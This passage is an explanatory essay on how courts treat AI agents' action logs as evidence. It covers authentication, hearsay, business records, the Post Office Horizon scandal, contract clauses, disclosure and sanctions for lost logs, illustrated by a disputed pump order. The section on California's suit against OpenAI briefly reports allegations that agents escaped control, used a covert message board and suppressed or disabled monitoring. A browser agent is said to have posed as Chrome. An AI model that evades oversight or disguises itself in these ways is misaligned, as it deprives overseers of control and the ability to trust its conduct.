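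### Proving that the log is genuine

Under Rule 901(a), the wholesaler needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine. One way to provide it, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe the process or system that produced the log and show that it "produces an accurate result". An engineer from the wholesaler could explain when the software writes each entry, who can edit the file and how the company tests the software.

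Lawyers seldom seem to use Rule 901(b)(9) to authenticate evidence. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, found 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discussed the rule. The party offering the evidence had relied on it in only two of them. Thirteen of the 19 mentioned a simpler method, testimony from a witness who knows what the item is. Parties often agree that a record is genuine, so written opinions cover only a fraction of cases.

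Two rules added in 2017 can spare the engineer from appearing in court. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can certify in writing that a system produces accurate results. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certificate to show that a copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes. The wholesaler would need the first certificate for the log and the second for the copy it exported. It would also have to give the vendor notice before trial and a chance to inspect the records and certificates.

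A certificate that a copy is exact doesn't rule out earlier edits to the log. Certificates can also fail because they omit too much. According to the essay, a federal court in New York refused to rule in advance that spreadsheets of encrypted messages were admissible, because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origin or reliability. A court in Mississippi rejected certificates for data about a UPS truck's movements because they didn't address the system's accuracy. A certificate for an agent's log should therefore identify the software version, the capture point and any known faults. The wholesaler can't certify the vendor's systems, so their contract should require the vendor to supply a certificate with each export.

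The vendor might claim that the wholesaler used AI to fabricate the log. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a draft federal evidence rule, Rule 901(c), for such claims. The vendor would first have to present evidence of fabrication. The wholesaler would then have to show that the log was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. The committee that drafted the rule isn't proposing it yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported having dealt with deepfakes. If the rule ever takes effect, a hash deposited on 1 March would be very good evidence for the wholesaler.

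### Why machine output often isn't hearsay

Courts distrust hearsay mainly because nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement. The federal rules define a statement as something a *person* asserts, so the hearsay rule may not apply to records that no person wrote.

The leading case is *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2015. A man charged with illegally re-entering the US said that officers had arrested him on the Mexican side of the border. One officer had read her coordinates from a handheld GPS device. The prosecution showed the jury a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack, labelled with those coordinates, on the US side.

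The court held that the satellite image contained no assertion. The program had placed and labelled the tack automatically from the coordinates, so no person had made the assertion in the label. If a person had placed and labelled the tack, the label would have been hearsay. The court treated machine malfunction and human tampering as problems of authentication. If the defendant had objected on that ground, the prosecution would have had to establish that Google Earth was reliable and accurate.

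This reasoning fits the wholesaler's software log well, because ordinary code recorded the time, the tool and the quantity, and nobody chose what to assert. It fits text written by a model less well, because a model can write a fluent but false account of its own actions, whereas Google Earth puts the same coordinates in the same place every time. On a literal reading, the model's text is still never hearsay, because the model isn't a person.

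Furman reports the committee's view that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee instead compares unreliable AI output to unreliable expert opinion. A Florida litigator objects in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that AI output is neither testimony nor human opinion. The comparison with experts works for a model that judges whether two paintings are similar, but it's less useful for a closing message that gives the quantity as 400, which is closer to an eyewitness's account.

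Many disputes about an agent's text can avoid this problem, because the hearsay rule depends on what a party wants the text to prove:

| Item | What a party wants to prove | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model's request for 400 | That the model made this request | Not hearsay, because the request is itself the disputed act |
| Agent's closing message | What the buyer read | Not hearsay |
| Agent's closing message | That the order was for 400 | Probably not hearsay on a literal reading, but unsettled, and weak evidence anyway |
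| Manager's note, "I checked the quantity" | That the manager checked it | Hearsay unless an exception applies |
| Sales representative's email with a delivery date | That the supplier planned to deliver then | Hearsay unless an exception applies, even inside a software log |

### The exception for business records

Rule 803(6) admits a business's ordinary records even if they are hearsay. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept it in the course of its regular activity, and making such records must have been its regular practice. A witness or a written certificate can establish these conditions. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or preparation makes it untrustworthy.

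The manager's note would probably qualify if managers at the wholesaler always add one when they approve a large order, but probably not if it is the only such note in the archive. The sales representative's email is harder to admit because he doesn't work for the wholesaler. His statement needs its own exception, even if the email is stored in a business log.

Reports written after the dispute began are also risky. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway wanted to use a statement its engineer had given after a crash, before he died. The US Supreme Court refused to treat it as an ordinary business record because its main use was in litigation, not in running the railway. A court could reject the wholesaler's summary of what went wrong, written after 20 March, for the same reason, but it is much less likely to reject the entries from 1 March.

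The vendor could still use the manager's note against the wholesaler, because the rules don't let a business exclude its own employees' statements about their work as hearsay. It's unclear whether this rule covers messages from the wholesaler's AI agent, since the drafters had human agents in mind.

An outside archive can make this exception harder to use, because its staff can testify about how they stored a file but not about how the wholesaler made it. Some courts let a business introduce another company's records if it relied on them in its own work, but an archive that only stores files doesn't do that. The wholesaler would still need its own witness or certificate.

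### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 requires a judge to check that an expert's opinion is based on sufficient facts and reliable methods. It's unclear whether that check applies when a party introduces an AI system's conclusion without an expert, but proposed Rule 707 would require it.

The first version, published in August 2025, covered "machine-generated evidence" other than the output of simple scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) heard testimony at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that, read literally, the term would include a computer printout.

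In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only products of artificial intelligence. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though in exceptional circumstances other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough. The party would also have to give reasonable notice.

The committee held off publishing the new version for comment so it could hear from technology experts first. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. The rule can't take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas essay. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while the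 civil liberties group ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

Even if the rule passed, it would cover little of an ordinary action record. It applies only to AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A log entry showing a request for 400 describes an event and contains no expert opinion. But if the wholesaler asked a model to read the logs and identify the cause of the error, the rule would cover the model's answer. The results of 200 replays of the pump order would probably also need an expert to explain what they imply about the original run.

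The draft is still useful to anyone choosing a custodian, because its explanatory note lists what a judge should examine. The list includes which records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. A vendor that deletes its logs after 30 days would do badly on several of these points. The note has no legal force, but a careful judge could ask the same questions about an expert's analysis today.

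### The Post Office Horizon cases

From 1999, the UK's Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting system supplied and run by the technology company Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters ran many branches as independent contractors, and their contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error. If Horizon showed more money than the branch had, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster.

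The Post Office was the alleged victim in these cases, but it also investigated most of them itself and took them to court without the public prosecutor. Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025) gives a reported total of more than 900 convictions based on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, for theft, fraud and false accounting.

Fujitsu held the detailed transaction logs, the records of known faults and the evidence of what its own engineers had done in branch accounts. The Post Office could request transaction data from Fujitsu, but the contract price covered only a limited number of requests. Sub-postmasters could see only recent transactions from their own branches, and they often lost that access after the Post Office suspended them.

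Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, was accused of stealing about £74,000. Before her trial in 2010, her expert repeatedly asked for more data and for information about Horizon's faults, but received only part of it. A Fujitsu engineer testified for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

The records that might have helped her came out only when 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. Those records included Fujitsu's Known Error Log. According to Paul Marshall, a barrister who has acted for sub-postmasters, the Post Office first disputed that the log existed, then called it irrelevant, and then argued that the log wasn't under its control. The EU's AI Act uses almost the same test of control to decide who must keep an AI system's logs.

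In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that Horizon had contained faults that could create false shortfalls. Fujitsu staff had also been able to change branch data remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. A sub-postmaster could therefore have been accused of entering a false transaction that an engineer had inserted, and only Fujitsu had the records to show which of them had entered it.

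In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It ruled that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the prosecutions an affront to the court's conscience. Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in May 2024.

### How the presumption worked

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected their accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended dropping this requirement. Since 2000, criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the presumption no longer applies if someone shows that the software may have been faulty. The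 party relying on the record must then prove that the software was working correctly.

That hurdle is higher than it sounds. The evidence of Horizon's faults, for example, was in Fujitsu's files. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) write in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that defendants typically lack logs, source code, expertise and money for experts. They quote the barrister Stephen Mason, who complains that the person who doubts the computer has to prove the fault even when the accuser has the information.

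The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames the convictions mainly on deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose evidence, rather than on the presumption. It argues that changing the presumption wouldn't protect anyone against a party that misleads the court. It also warns that requiring prosecutors to prove that every device worked could slow down cases, since so many now involve computer evidence.

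Lawal and colleagues reply that the presumption allowed the miscarriages of justice because individual sub-postmasters couldn't gather enough evidence to rebut it. They want the prosecution to prove that software evidence is reliable and to disclose error reports, maintenance records, transaction logs and any remote access.

An honest prosecutor would have disclosed the faults under the existing rules, as the ministry says, but the presumption also let the Post Office bring a case without first checking whether Horizon was reliable. Reversing the presumption wouldn't be enough if courts then accepted routine assurances, such as the standard statements Fujitsu staff signed saying that the system had been working properly. A certificate is useful only if the other side can test it against the logs. The list of records from Lawal and colleagues is therefore a more valuable reform than changing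 the burden of proof alone.

The presumption belongs to criminal law. Mayer Brown says the civil courts never adopted it, and suggests this may partly explain why Horizon's faults came out in civil litigation. Even so, in 2007 the Post Office won a civil claim for about £26,000 against Lee Castleton, a sub-postmaster who represented himself. The judge held that Castleton had to disprove accounts he had signed. The Bates case probably went differently because it had many claimants, who could together pay for lawyers and experts.

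In a call for evidence that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice proposed to separate evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, from evidence that a device captures, such as text messages and photographs. Only the first kind would lose the benefit of the presumption or face new rules. An agent's log doesn't fit neatly into either group, because the order sent to the supplier resembles a captured message, but the quantity in it came from an AI model and a unit conversion.

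No reform had followed by September 2026, when the ministry's page still promised a summary of responses "in due course". In January 2026 the government responded to a separate review of how prosecutors disclose evidence. Jarvis (2026), in *Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences*, committed the government to modernising the disclosure system, which at least addresses the part of the problem the ministry considers most important. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* pointed to revelations that the courts service had covered up a software fault that caused evidence to be lost, to be overwritten or to appear lost.

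### Clauses that make one party's records conclusive

Companies can settle some of these questions in advance by agreeing in a contract that one party's records are conclusive, which means that the other party can't dispute them in court. English courts generally enforce such clauses between businesses, except in cases of fraud. Many clauses also make an exception for "manifest error", a mistake so obvious that nobody could reasonably argue about it.

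Suppose the supply agreement makes the supplier's order confirmation conclusive except for fraud or manifest error, and the confirmation gives the quantity as 4,000. The wholesaler would probably have to pay even if the supplier's own system had changed 400 to 4,000, because an order ten times the usual size is suspicious but could be genuine.

Courts may still limit what "conclusive" means. In *Sara & Hossein Asset Holdings v Blacks Outdoor Retail* (2023), a lease made the landlord's certificate of service charges conclusive. The UK Supreme Court held that the tenant had to pay the certified sum straight away but could argue afterwards that it hadn't owed the money. Under that approach, the wholesaler might have to pay 180,000 euros for the extra pumps and then sue to get it back.

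The clause also binds only the companies that agreed to it, so it wouldn't prevent the vendor from disputing the confirmation. If a business imposes the clause through its standard terms, an English court may ask whether it's reasonable. Under EU consumer law, terms that unduly restrict the evidence available to a consumer may be unfair, so a vendor may not be able to rely on such a clause against a private user.

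A deadline for objecting can have much the same effect as a conclusive clause. If the agreement makes every confirmation final after seven days, the wholesaler's right to object ends on 8 March, 12 days before the pumps arrive, so the period should start on delivery instead.

A better model is the European Commission's 1994 template agreement for companies that exchange orders electronically. It makes properly kept records evidence of their contents unless someone produces contrary evidence. The wholesaler and the supplier could also agree that the quantity is final only if the signed order and the signed receipt match. If they don't match, each company should have to produce the logs behind its version.

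### Ranking the custodians for the pump order

The ranking below applies to a dispute between the wholesaler and the supplier. It assumes the outside custodian received a readable copy of the wholesaler's log on 1 March.

| Question | Best placed | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the log genuine? | Outside custodian, which had a copy before the dispute | Vendor, which has a separate record of the model's request | Wholesaler, which could have edited its log |
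| Can it overcome a hearsay objection? | Wholesaler, whose staff can explain the approvals and notes | Vendor, which can explain only its own records | Outside custodian, which can explain only storage |
| Was the system reliable? | Wholesaler, which runs the unit conversion and has its change history | Vendor, which can vouch only for the model service | Outside custodian, which ran neither system |
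| How much weight does it deserve? | Outside custodian | Vendor | Wholesaler, unless the entry goes against its own interest |

If the wholesaler sued the vendor instead, the vendor would have just as much reason to favour its own version, so its record would no longer carry more weight. Hearsay matters least, because the software generated most of the important entries.

An outside copy is most persuasive when the wholesaler can also provide a witness who understands the software. A trial could come years after the order, when the engineer who built the logging may have left. The wholesaler should therefore have the engineer write and sign a description of the system when it goes live, update it after each change, and deposit every version with the log.

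## How a missing or withheld record affects liability

A court can consider only the records it receives. The party whose log would most damage its own case has the strongest reason to claim that another company holds the log, that it is gone or that it never existed. These claims have different legal consequences, and some harm the party less than producing the log would.

### Whether a deployer must fetch its vendor's log

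In a US federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records in the other's "possession, custody, or control". Control can extend to records that another company stores, but courts disagree about how far. Federal courts in California generally require that the party have a legal right to get the record on demand, while those in New York also count records that the party has the practical ability to get.

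Suppose the supplier sues the wholesaler in a US federal court for the price of the pumps, and asks for the vendor's records of the order. Whether the wholesaler has to fetch them depends on the record and the test:

| Vendor's record | Legal right | Practical ability |
|---|---|---|
| Log that the contract lets the wholesaler export | Must fetch it | Must fetch it |
| Log that the vendor usually supplies on request, with no duty to do so | Probably not | Probably must fetch it |
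| Readable reasoning trace that the vendor shows no customer | No | No |

A right to export therefore also helps the wholesaler's opponents. A party's duty to preserve evidence normally covers whatever it controls, so a wholesaler that expected a lawsuit on 20 March and let the vendor delete the log on 31 March could be responsible for the loss. The right is still worth having, because without it the wholesaler might have no copy to use in its own defense.

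The supplier can also subpoena the vendor, even though the vendor is not a party to the lawsuit. But a company outside the lawsuit usually has no duty to preserve anything before the subpoena arrives, and by April the vendor's log would be gone.

Even a party with full control of its logs doesn't always have to produce them. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) explains that the judge who ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of ChatGPT conversations refused to make the New York Times produce logs of its own use of AI. The Times would have had to check more than 80,000 entries for confidential legal material, which the judge estimated would take over 1,300 hours and cost upwards of $1 million. She found that the logs weren't relevant to the central issue, and that the cost would have been disproportionate even if they were. The wholesaler would struggle to make the same argument about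 cost for a single order that its software can find by number.

### What EU law makes a defendant disclose

Courts in continental Europe generally order much less disclosure than American courts. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on product liability gives people injured by a defective product a stronger right to evidence, but it does not cover the pump order.

A consumer case could fall within it. Suppose an agent launched in 2027 manages a family's heating and turns it off during their winter holiday. The pipes freeze and burst, causing 30,000 euros of damage to the house. The family says it gave the agent the right return date, and the vendor denies this. The vendor's log would probably settle the dispute.

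Lost data can also count as damage under the Directive, but only if nobody used them for work. The law professor whose agent deleted a syllabus and lecture notes would therefore get nothing for those files. A family could claim for deleted photographs, though probably not if it could restore them from a backup at no cost.

In the heating case, the family must first present enough facts and evidence to make its claim plausible, such as the thermostat's history and the holiday booking. Under Article 9, the court must then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the log contains trade secrets, the court can limit who sees it. The court can also require the vendor to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the recitals, which introduce and explain the law, disclosure can include a new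 document compiled from existing evidence, so the vendor might have to produce a readable timeline of what the agent received and did.

The Directive doesn't define "at the defendant's disposal". If the agent's maker built it on another company's model, logs the maker can download are probably at its disposal, but logs that only the model company can read may not be. The recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law, but the family could also sue the model company as the manufacturer of a defective component, which would give that company its own duty to disclose.

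The bigger gap is that the Directive usually doesn't cover deployers. A landlord who runs the heating agent for tenants normally isn't the product's manufacturer or seller, so a tenant can't use the Directive to sue the landlord or demand the landlord's logs. The tenant would have to rely on national law for both, even if those logs were the best evidence against the vendor.

### When a court must presume a defect

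Normally the family has to prove that the agent was defective, that the family suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. Article 10(2)(a) requires the court to presume the defect if the vendor fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires. The family doesn't have to show that the vendor meant to hide anything, but it still has to prove the damage. The court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is typical of the defect, as burst pipes are when heating fails in winter. The vendor can rebut either presumption with other evidence.

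The outcome is less clear if the vendor deleted the log before the family sued. The vendor could argue that it didn't fail to disclose anything because the log was no longer at its disposal. A court might be unsympathetic if the deletion came after the family's first complaint, but the text of Article 10 doesn't address deletion.

Under Article 10(2)(b), a product is also presumed defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. According to Recital 46, a missing logging function counts as such a breach if EU or national law requires the product to have one.

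This will help fewer people than it seems. The AI Act requires a logging function only in high-risk systems, and an agent that manages one home's heating probably isn't one. The recital also describes a product without the means to log, so it doesn't clearly cover a vendor that built the function and then deleted its logs. And a recital isn't binding, though it helps courts interpret the law.

Article 10(4) may be more useful to a claimant without a log. It applies if technical complexity makes a defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is *likely* for the court to presume it. In a case about AI, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes proof difficult. If the family could show that it had forwarded the correct booking to the agent and that the heating went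 off anyway, a court might well find a defect likely.

### What US courts can do about a lost log

If a party still has a log and defies an order to produce it, a US federal court can treat the disputed facts as proved. If the log is lost, the court has to apply Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which sets stricter conditions for imposing sanctions.

The article *Amended Rule 37(e)* reproduces the rule's conditions for a court to act against a party that lost electronic data. The party must have had a duty to preserve the data because of an existing or expected lawsuit, and must have lost them by failing to take reasonable steps. The data must also be impossible to restore or replace. A copy held by someone else can therefore protect the party that lost the original as well as its opponent.

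If the loss harms the other side's case, the court can order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. It might let the jury hear about the loss or order the party that lost the record to pay for extra investigation. Mondaq's *Electronic Discovery Information Governance Tip of the Month* describes a California case in which the court ordered milder measures of this kind against a plaintiff who had made no effort to preserve documents and had lost some electronic messages.

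The harshest sanctions require a finding that the party that lost the data intended to deprive the other side of it. According to the text e-Discovery Team reproduces, the court may then presume that the data were unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against that party. *Rule 37(e)*, another article on the change, points out that the other side doesn't have to prove separately that the loss harmed its case before the jury gets such an instruction.

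Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts allowed juries to draw this conclusion from negligence alone. According to the National Law Review, the committee that rewrote the rule rejected even gross negligence as a basis. The committee reasoned that carelessly lost data could have favoured either side. The stricter standard is fair to a company that loses a log by accident, but intent is hard to prove when deletion is automatic. In the Tesla case, for example, Judge Bloom found negligence but not enough evidence of intent.

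Automatic deletion isn't a complete excuse. In a 2006 note on an earlier version of the rule, the committee wrote that a party may not let a routine process continue in order to destroy specific information it has to preserve (reproduced in *Notes on 2006 amendments to FRCP 37(f) (now 37(e))*). But the pump vendor probably had no duty to preserve its log when it deleted it on 31 March, because it first heard from the wholesaler's lawyer on 8 April. A letter on 21 March would have put the vendor in a much weaker position.

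### What California is seeking from OpenAI

The most prominent lawsuit over the acts of AI agents is California's case against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026. It concerns the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. Much of the introduction to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is about missing information.

The state had already served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. Unlike private companies, the state can use such a subpoena to compel a company to provide information before anyone has sued. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

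According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. It allegedly answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

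These are one side's allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with the state (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Both accounts could be partly true, because OpenAI may have published a great deal about one incident and very little about the other 80.

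The state first needs a complete list of incidents, since it can't ask for the log of an incident it doesn't know about. After that, the obvious records to request are the agents' transcripts, the message board that METR decoded, the alerts from OpenAI's monitoring tools and the staff's responses to those alerts. Some of these records may be incomplete. Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's finding that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off.

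The financial penalties may be too small to change OpenAI's behaviour. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation of its unfair competition law. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, but it could count them differently and reach a much larger figure. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged violations and court orders requiring it to change its practices. Rule 37(e) is a federal rule, so it won't govern any missing logs in this state court case.

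One of the few other lawsuits over an agent's acts is Amazon's November 2025 suit against the AI company Perplexity. Amazon alleged that the shopping agent in Perplexity's Comet browser posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. If it did, Amazon's server logs don't reliably show which visits came from the agent, and Perplexity's logs would be better evidence.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement accuse it of concealing for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their content. The case concerns chat logs, but the same problem can arise with agents' logs, so anyone requesting them should also ask which search tools the vendor's own engineers use.

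### When withholding a log pays

Suppose a claimant seeks 1 million euros from a vendor whose log shows that its agent was at fault. The claimant has a 70% chance of winning with the log and 30% without it. If the log is missing, the vendor faces an expected sanction of 100,000 euros, meaning the average cost after allowing for the chance that the court imposes none. With invented figures like these, the vendor's expected costs are easy to compare:

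| What happens | Claimant's chance of winning | Expected damages | Expected sanction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor produces the log | 70% | €700,000 | €0 | €700,000 |
| Log is missing, no presumption | 30% | €300,000 | €100,000 | €400,000 |
| Log is missing, court presumes a defect | 80% | €800,000 | €100,000 | €900,000 |

Without a presumption, withholding the log saves the vendor 300,000 euros. The expected sanction would have to exceed 400,000 euros to remove the advantage. If courts imposed sanctions in only one case in five, each sanction would have to exceed 2 million euros, twice the damages in dispute.

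A presumption works better because it takes away the benefit of hiding the log, but only if courts are fairly certain to apply it. If the presumption raises the claimant's chance of winning from 30% to 80%, the court must apply it in more than 60% of such cases before the vendor does better by producing the log. A rule that requires proof of intent could easily fall short of that. If claimants could prove intent in only 20% of cases, their average chance of winning would be 40%, and withholding the log would cost the vendor 500,000 euros, 200,000 less than producing it.

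However, a presumption also penalizes vendors that lose logs by accident. Suppose a disk failure destroys a log that would have cleared the vendor and cut the claimant's chance of winning to 10%. The vendor's expected damages would rise from 100,000 to 800,000 euros. The Directive reduces this risk by letting the vendor rebut the presumption, so a vendor with a copy elsewhere faces little risk. The EU's approach therefore suits agents' logs better than the American one, since copies are cheap and the vendor is the party that can make them.

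The calculation leaves out legal fees, damage to the vendor's reputation and possible criminal charges for destroying evidence, all of which give the vendor more reason to disclose. It also assumes the claimant's lawyers can tell a log is missing, which they often can't unless another company's record refers to it.

### Never recording anything

In the same example, a vendor that never kept a log would face expected damages of 300,000 euros and no sanction, which is a lower cost than in any row of the table.

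Rule 37(e) doesn't apply to this vendor, which never had a log to lose. The Boston Bar Association's *The Impact of Recent Revisions to Fed. R. Civ. P. 37(e)* explains that courts can act under the rule only when a party has lost information that it should have preserved. Article 9 of the EU Directive has a similar gap, because a court can order a vendor to compile existing evidence but not to produce records that no software made. A missing logging function would trigger the presumption only if a law required logging. A claimant could still try Article 10(4), but would need other evidence that a defect was likely.

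VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict in *Behind the Curtain* that lawyers will push AI companies to be less candid about risks, because honest warnings become evidence that the company knew of the danger. Their column is about memos and public statements, but the same reasoning applies to logs, and lawyers may well notice this.

However, a company has to decide whether to log before it knows whose side the log will support. Suppose a log raises the claimant's chance of winning to 70% when the agent was at fault and cuts it to 10% when it wasn't, compared with 30% if there is no log. If the agent is at fault in a share *f* of disputes, logging and disclosing everything costs the same as not logging when:

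0.7*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*) = 0.3

This gives *f* = 1/3. A company that expects its agent to be at fault in fewer than a third of disputes saves money by keeping logs, even before counting their value for finding bugs. Companies with the worst agents gain the most from not logging, which is a strong argument for making logs compulsory when an agent can cause serious harm.

For smaller matters, a contract can do the same job. The wholesaler and the supplier could list the entries each must keep and agree that if one of them can't produce an entry, the other's version stands unless there is convincing evidence against it. The clause should apply whether the company deleted the entry, lost it or never recorded it, and should cover entries the company's vendor was supposed to keep. If the wholesaler couldn't show what quantity its software had sent, it would have to pay for 4,000 pumps unless it found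 other convincing evidence of an order for 400. With 180,000 euros at risk, it would have good reason to test its logging before the first order.
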